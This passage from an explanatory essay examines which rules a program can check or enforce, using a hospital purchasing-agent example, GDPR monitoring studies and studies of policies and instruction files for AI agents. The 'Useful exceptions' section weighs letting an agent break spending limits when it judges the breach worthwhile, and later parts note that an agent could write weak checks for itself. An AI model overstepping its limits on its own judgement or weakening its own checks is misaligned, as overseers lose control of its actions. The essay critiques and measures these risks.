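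The enforcer therefore needs a reason to act, which may require another norm with its own enforcer. Grossi and colleagues conclude that this chain of norms ends only where violations are impossible or penalties are automatic. In the organ example, the system informs the board automatically, but nothing in the plan makes the board respond.

### Useful exceptions

Blocking a forbidden act prevents it even when breaking the rule would be right. Suppose a ventilator fails on a Saturday night and a replacement costs 7,000 euros. A gate that enforces the 5,000-euro limit would block the order. Under sanctions, the agent could buy the ventilator and the hospital could excuse the violation on Monday. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues likewise assume that agents may sometimes violate norms to keep their autonomy, and that this can benefit the whole system.

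Grossi and colleagues note that Admiral Nelson became a hero after he defied orders and defeated a Spanish fleet, but would have faced a court martial if he had lost. They model this kind of tolerance with a condition on an action's result. For example, a robot arm may pull a block out of a tower provided that the rest of the tower stays in place. A gate cannot apply such a condition in advance unless it can predict the result. It could instead let the action go ahead and reverse it if the result is bad, but this works only for reversible actions, such as a database update, and not for a battle.

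The value of exceptions depends on how common they are and how much they save. Suppose nine out of ten orders above the limit waste 2,000 euros each and the tenth saves 30,000. Allowing all ten gains the hospital 12,000 euros, so a strict block would be a mistake. If the tenth saves only 10,000, allowing them all loses 8,000 and the block is better.

The hospital can often avoid this choice by holding large orders until a manager approves them. This would stop the nine wasteful orders and allow the tenth, if the manager answers in time. For emergencies at night, the hospital could let the agent place one order without approval and review it the next morning. Capping that order at 10,000 euros would limit the cost of a bad decision to that amount.

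The objection is therefore weak where a person can approve exceptions quickly, and stronger where exceptions are urgent and hard to foresee. It is weak for the compatibility check, because an incompatible organ can kill the recipient and no sanction would undo that. An agent allowed to break rules for good reasons will also break them when it wrongly thinks its reasons are good.

### The strongest honest promise

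What the hospital can promise depends on whether its program can check the norm and whether it can block a violation:

| Norm | Checkable by the program? | Blockable? | Strongest honest promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place no order above 5,000 euros | Yes | Yes | No order above 5,000 euros will leave through the ordering system |
| Pay each supplier before the books close | Yes | No | We will detect every missed payment when the books close, and report it to the finance office that day |
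| Buy only equipment suited to the ward | No | Yes | No equipment order will go out until a nurse has approved it |
| Leave no copy of a bidder's prices on the software company's servers | No | No | We have forbidden copies, but we cannot tell whether any exist |

The hospital can improve the second promise by authorizing the monitor to pay suppliers. The hospital can then promise to pay every undisputed invoice on time, as long as there is money in the account.

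## How written rulebooks divide among the grades

The hospital's rules were invented to illustrate the grades, so they don't show how common each grade is. Several studies have sorted the clauses of real laws and policies by whether a program could check them. The shares they report range from about 4 to 94 per cent, largely because the studies address different questions and count different things.

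### Sorting a data-protection law

Arfelt, Basin and Debois (2019), in *Monitoring the GDPR*, asked which parts of the European Union's data protection law a program can check from a log. A provision qualified if it requires somebody to take one specific, observable action in response to another, such as deleting data after a request. They listed the articles that did not qualify under three headings, which gives these totals for the law's 99 articles:

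| Treatment | Articles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Does not concern an individual organisation's compliance | 47 | The powers of supervisory authorities |
| Concerns the organisation, but not what its systems do | 33 | Appointing a data protection officer |
| Regulates content or needs interpretation | 10 | A child's consent |
| Contains a part that they wrote as a formula | 8 | Erasing data on request |

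Article 9, on sensitive data such as health records, appears in none of their lists.

The second group is out of scope because organisations take these actions so seldom that people can check them without a program. A program could also check some of them. For example, Article 33 generally gives an organisation 72 hours after learning of a data breach to report it, and a program could check this if the organisation recorded when it learned of the breach and when it reported it.

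Seven of the eight articles with formulas contain something that a program can monitor. That is 7 per cent of all 99 articles, 13 per cent of the 52 that may bind an individual organisation, and 37 per cent of the 19 left after excluding the second group. Arfelt and colleagues point out that the provisions they can verify are among those with the highest fines, so counting articles understates their importance.

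The eighth article, Article 5, contains two principles that could be written as formulas but not monitored. Under one, an organisation may keep personal data no longer than necessary. The formula for this principle requires the organisation to delete all collected data eventually but sets no deadline, so no finite log can prove a violation.

The other principle limits data to what is necessary for their purpose. Its formula requires the organisation to eventually use all the data it collects. This has the same defect and is also too strict, because an airline has good reason to collect emergency contacts it may never use. Neither formula includes necessity, the part of both principles that requires judgement.

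### The right to erasure, from text to formula

Article 17(1) gives people the right, on certain grounds, to have an organisation erase their data "without undue delay". Arfelt and colleagues turned this into a formula in four steps:

1. They identified the action that triggers the duty, a request for deletion, and the action that fulfils it, the deletion.
2. They decided what the log must contain about each action: the kind of data, the particular item and the person. The item matters because a passenger may want an airline to remove his ex-wife as an emergency contact but keep his father.
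3. They replaced "without undue delay" with 30 days, because the law's preamble mentions a limit of one month.
4. They wrote the duty in metric first-order temporal logic, the language of the MonPoly monitor.

The result, with the names slightly simplified, is:

`deletion_request(kind, item, person) IMPLIES EVENTUALLY[0, 30 days] delete(kind, item, person)`

If a customer asks for deletion on 1 March and the log shows none by 31 March, the program reports a violation. A person must first decide whether the customer had a valid ground and whether one of the law's exceptions applied, because the program does not check either. The formula is more lenient than the law's text in some cases. An organisation that could delete an address in a minute but waits 29 days satisfies the formula, though a court might find the delay undue.

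The paper gives two versions of a second formula, which forbids further use of the data. In the main text the ban starts with the erasure request, but in the table of formulas it starts with the deletion. An organisation that receives a request on day 0, uses the data on day 5 and deletes them on day 20 violates the first version but complies with the second. Both are plausible readings of a right to erasure, so choosing between them means interpreting the law.

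### What a foundation's log revealed

Arfelt and colleagues tested their formulas on a log from the Dreyer Foundation, which awards grants to support the legal and architectural professions. It contains 12,151 events from 587 applications between December 2013 and June 2015. The entries describe office work and don't mention consent or legal grounds, so the researchers had to translate them:

| Entry in the log | Translation |
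|---|---|
| Application received | The applicant consented to processing, since the form requires a ticked box |
| Review | The foundation used the application |
| Approve | The foundation had a legal ground to use the applicant's account number |
| Retract application | The applicant requested deletion |
| Notify (rejected) | The foundation deleted the application |

MonPoly then found 17 violations almost instantly. In seven cases, applicants had submitted an account number before the foundation approved their application, so it had no ground to process the number. In another, the foundation paid out money although the log contained no approval. In eight cases, the foundation never deleted an application that the applicant had withdrawn. In the last case, somebody recorded a payment after the file was marked complete. The GDPR did not yet apply when the foundation produced the log, so the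 foundation was not obliged to meet these requirements at the time.

The paper states that none of the 17 is a false positive by the letter of the law. This holds only if the log is complete and the translation is correct. The payment without an approval in the log may have been approved but not logged. The translation could also hide violations, because it counts every rejection notice as a deletion. If the foundation had sent the notice but kept the file, the translated log would still record the application as deleted.

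The log also lacked entries for access requests and for data shared with other companies. A program can in principle check the articles on these subjects, but the foundation would have had to record more, so for this monitor they were verifiable only with extra resources.

### What resisted an enforceable specification

To prevent violations, a program needs a specification that also states which actions it can block or cause. In *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification*, Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić (2024) tried to derive one from DAPRECO, an existing collection of formulas that its developers say covers most of the GDPR. They converted 966 formulas into the logic that MonPoly uses and closely examined the provisions from seven articles.

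They found unclear terms, unused variables and mistakes about time. Article 7(1), for example, requires an organisation that relies on consent to be able to demonstrate that the person consented. In simplified form, the existing formula read:

`data processing relies on consent AND the person gives consent IMPLIES the organisation can demonstrate the consent`

In the old formula, both conditions had to hold at the same moment. People usually consent before the organisation processes their data, so the duty would hardly ever have arisen. Hublet and colleagues corrected this by adding the operator ONCE, so that the person must have given consent at some time up to the present. They also rewrote the terms so that processing is based on consent, as in the law, rather than on a purpose.

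Legal experts had approved the original formalisation of this article. According to Hublet and colleagues, the experts probably missed the errors because nobody had documented what the terms meant and because the original logic represented time in a complicated way. No legal experts took part in the 2024 study, so its corrections also need legal review.

The corrected formula is enforceable, since a program can block processing whenever the organisation is unable to demonstrate consent. But the formula relies on the organisation's own system to report whether it can do so. A lawyer still has to decide the hardest question in the article, which is whether evidence such as a ticked box from 2019 would convince a court.

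Hublet and colleagues want a specification to meet four requirements, and a tool can test only the first, which is that the specification is enforceable. The other three are that the system can report and carry out the actions the specification mentions, that the specification is faithful to the law, and that both lawyers and engineers can understand it.

### Policies for AI agents

A company's policy for an AI agent covers less ground than a law, and the company knows which tools the agent has. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), Hong, She and colleagues examined policies for an airline's customer-service agent, a car's voice assistant and a medical-records assistant. They set aside sentences that only gave information or stated requirements the agent could not fulfil. They then judged whether ordinary program code could enforce each remaining requirement, for example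 by checking the inputs to a tool.

| Policy | Candidate requirements | In scope | Enforceable by code | Share of those in scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 120 | 51 | 42 | 82% |
| Car | 18 | 18 | 17 | 94% |
| Medical records | 88 | 57 | 34 | 60% |
| Total | 226 | 126 | 93 | 74% |

One enforceable rule forbids the airline's agent from canceling a trip if the passenger has already flown part of it. A program can look up the flights before it allows the cancellation. Of the 93 enforceable requirements, 88 need only simple checks like this one.

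The other 33 fall mainly into four groups. Some regulate tone, for example by requiring the medical assistant to remain neutral. Some forbid the agent to make up information, and some rely on common sense to define their terms. The last group prescribes a procedure, such as asking for the customer's details before the details of the trip. These steps take place in conversation, so a program can't check their order as easily as it can check the order of tool calls.

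The 74 per cent figure applies to policies written to be verifiable. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 sets of tests for the security and safety of AI agents. In 49 of them, the designers stated no requirements, and in another 19 they stated only goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe", without defining the term. Only seven contained verifiable rules, and the airline and car policies come from this group. Language models produced the medical policy, and the researchers had asked one of those models for verifiable rules. The figure also excludes the sentences that the researchers set aside. When those are included, code can enforce 41 per cent of the 226 candidates.

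In *PolicyGuard*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) argue that compliance often depends on the conversation rather than on the inputs to any one tool. Their verifier, a language model, reads the whole dialogue. In tests of three agents under the same airline policy, it raised the share of tasks completed in all four attempts by 6 to 12 percentage points.

The two findings are compatible. A program can check in a database whether a flight has left, but checking whether a customer agreed to a change requires reading the chat. Hong and colleagues avoid this by having the program ask for confirmation in a fixed form. The rule becomes checkable because the customer has to agree in a different way.

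Even when a requirement can be written as code, the translation may go wrong. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, had a language model extract rules from the airline policy and a retailer's policy. Structural defects affected 37 per cent of the airline rules and 13 per cent of the retail rules. For example, the instruction to authenticate the customer before doing anything became a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that perform the authentication.

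Of 79 candidate rules for the airline, 10 passed all the checks. These 10 and the 42 enforceable requirements come from the same policy, so the number of rules is a poor measure of how much of a policy they cover. When Yu and colleagues enforced the compiled rules, the share of an agent's state-changing actions that broke clauses in their reference version of the policy fell from 66 to 3 per cent.

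### Instructions for coding agents

Software developers give coding agents instructions in plain text files. In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied these files in 64 popular software projects. Language models split the text into 2,116 statements and classified them, and people checked a sample of 100. In all, 1,361 statements were instructions to do or avoid something, and the rest were descriptions.

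Only 17 per cent of the instructions concerned reasoning, communication or style alone. The other 83 per cent concerned something a computer can observe: the content of files (38 per cent), a single event such as a command (29 per cent), or several connected events (16 per cent). But a program can observe an event without knowing whether it is the one the instruction means:

| Instruction | What the monitor needs |
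|---|---|
| "Never push to main directly" | Only the command that changes the project's main version |
| "Run the full test suite before committing" | The project's test command, and a memory of earlier events |
| "Do not update dependencies without approval" | Whether the user gave approval for this task |
| "Always explain your reasoning before changes" | A judgement about what the agent wrote |

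Only 26.4 per cent of the observable instructions, or about 22 per cent of all the instructions, named everything a fixed rule would need. Most of the others referred to something specific to the project, such as "the full test suite". A program can check that kind of instruction, without changing the requirement, if somebody reliable supplies the missing detail, such as the right test command. In Zheng and colleagues' system, the agent can write such rules itself, and it could name a command that tests almost nothing. They therefore claim safety guarantees only for rules loaded before the agent starts.

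In *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (2026), Yan asked, more narrowly, whether Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a built-in control that covered the whole of each security rule in 481 public instruction files without extra code. A language model identified 870 security rules and found such a control for 16.6 per cent of them. Two security practitioners then independently reviewed a sample of 180 passages. After they resolved their disagreements and applied the strictest standard, the estimate fell to 4.4 per cent.

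The rule "do not run rails credentials" matches a built-in control, because a developer can block that exact command. No built-in control matches "never commit secrets or tokens", because the controls inspect commands and file locations, not file contents. A separate scanner could look for secrets, so many of the rules without a matching control are verifiable with extra resources. Both rules are ordinary sentences in the same file, so the developer gets no warning that only one of them has a matching control.

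Yan also found that the search for words such as "never" and "must" caught only about two thirds of the security rules in a sample of files. The percentages therefore apply to rules worded this way, and the share of matches may be different among the rules the search missed.

### How narrowing changes a clause

The airline's agent has to follow the rule "Do not proactively offer compensation unless the user explicitly asks for it". The conversation is on the record, but a program can't always determine what counts as asking explicitly, so the rule is observable but undecidable. Hong and colleagues suggest a possible replacement, which blocks the compensation tools until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". This version is directly computable, but it gives different answers:

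| Conversation | Original rule | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| The customer writes "Please compensate me for the delay", and the agent pays | Allowed | Blocked |
| The customer only complains about the delay, and the agent pays | Forbidden | Blocked |
| The customer replies "compensation" without prompting, and the agent pays | Allowed | Allowed |
| The agent offers compensation first, the customer replies "compensation", and the agent pays | Forbidden | Allowed |

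The replacement rule blocks a legitimate payment in the first row and misses a violation in the last. It regulates when the agent may use a tool, rather than what the agent may offer, as the original did. Hong and colleagues call the replacement weaker but more precise, though it is stricter for a customer who asks in a full sentence.

It is also not an approximation as Alechina and colleagues use the term, because their method never flags an agent that complied with the original norm. A cautious designer could list only phrases that certainly count as requests and send every other case to a person. The program would then decide fewer cases, but the rule would stay closer to the original.

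### The EU's AI Act

In *Not Self-Decidable* (2026), Rhodes tested whether language models can tell which regulatory conditions a program could check. The study used 175 conditions from the European Union's AI Act, which regulates the developers and users of AI systems, and 56 from guidance by FINRA, which oversees American securities brokers. A condition counts as decidable if a fixed procedure can return the exact answer from stated facts, without interpretation. For example, a program can check whether a company kept its logs for 24 months, but not whether a disclosure is adequate.

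A language model also supplied the reference labels for the laws. By these labels, 153 of the 231 conditions were decidable, or 66 per cent. The paper's accuracy figures imply 117 of 175 for the AI Act alone, or 67 per cent. Other models gave very different totals for the same 231 conditions:

| Model | Share it called decidable |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18% |
| Claude Opus | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 | 63% |
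| Claude Sonnet | 66% |
| A small DeepSeek reasoning model, added later | 73% |

The first four models disagreed on 65 per cent of the AI Act's conditions and unanimously labelled only 24 of the 175 as decidable. More detailed instructions with worked examples reduced the disagreement on the Act to 34 per cent. But across both texts, where the models newly agreed, their labels matched the reference labels only 58 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent where they had agreed from the start. The four models are fairly old and the fifth is small, so the strongest current models may do better. Showing this would still require reference labels from several legal experts.

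The study classifies each condition by the kind of question involved, not by whether a regulator could obtain the facts. For example, the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, and an inspector with access to the files could have a program check the dates. The data used to train such systems must also be "sufficiently representative". A statistician could compare the data with the people the system will serve, but somebody has to decide how close is sufficient.

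Providers must also report a serious incident, generally within 15 days of becoming aware of it. Counting the days is simple arithmetic, so this part of the duty is decidable. However, the regulator sees only the date of the report. Evidence of when the company became aware is in its internal messages, or perhaps only in an employee's memory. Unless the regulator can demand those messages or a whistleblower comes forward, it has only indirect evidence of that date.

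### Is there a general share?

The main results answer different questions:

| Rulebook | Unit | Test | Share that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | 99 articles | A program can monitor some part of the article from a suitable log | 7% |
| Three policies for AI agents | 126 requirements | Code can enforce it | 74% |
| Instructions for coding agents | 1,361 instructions | A computer can observe the conduct | 83% |
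| The same instructions | 1,361 instructions | Observable, and the text names everything a rule needs | 22% |
| Security rules for Claude Code | 870 rules | An existing control covers the whole rule | 4–17% |
| AI Act | 175 conditions | A fixed procedure can decide it from stated facts | 67% |

Counting whole rules instead of single conditions can change the result a great deal. Rhodes also had a person sort 53 whole FINRA rules, and 20 of them, or 38 per cent, were decidable. A whole rule is decidable only if all its conditions are. If two thirds of conditions were decidable, independently of one another, a program could fully decide 44 per cent of rules with two conditions and 30 per cent of rules with three. A person labelled the whole rules and a model labelled the conditions, so the choice of unit may not explain the entire difference.

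The records assumed to be available matter as much. In the study of American health-privacy rules, standard message formats would have raised the share of basic statements that a program can settle from 34 to 80 per cent. A record may also be less useful than it looks. Rhodes describes a rule that forbids a bank's agent to mark a customer's consent as logged without explicit consent. The agent itself fills in the consent field, so a program that read the field would only repeat the agent's claim.

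The evidence therefore does not support a general estimate of the share of norms that can be checked. The samples are also unrepresentative, as they consist of one data protection law, a few policies chosen because they were verifiable, and public files from software projects. However, each of these rulebooks contains some requirements that a program can check and others that need judgement, often within the same clause.

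An organisation can still produce a useful figure for its own rulebook if it names the monitor, the records and the unit it counts. It should also count each clause twice, once as written and once after any narrowing. The airline's rule on compensation would then be classed as a matter of judgement in the first count and as checkable by a program in the second, and readers could see that the airline had improved its score by changing the rule.
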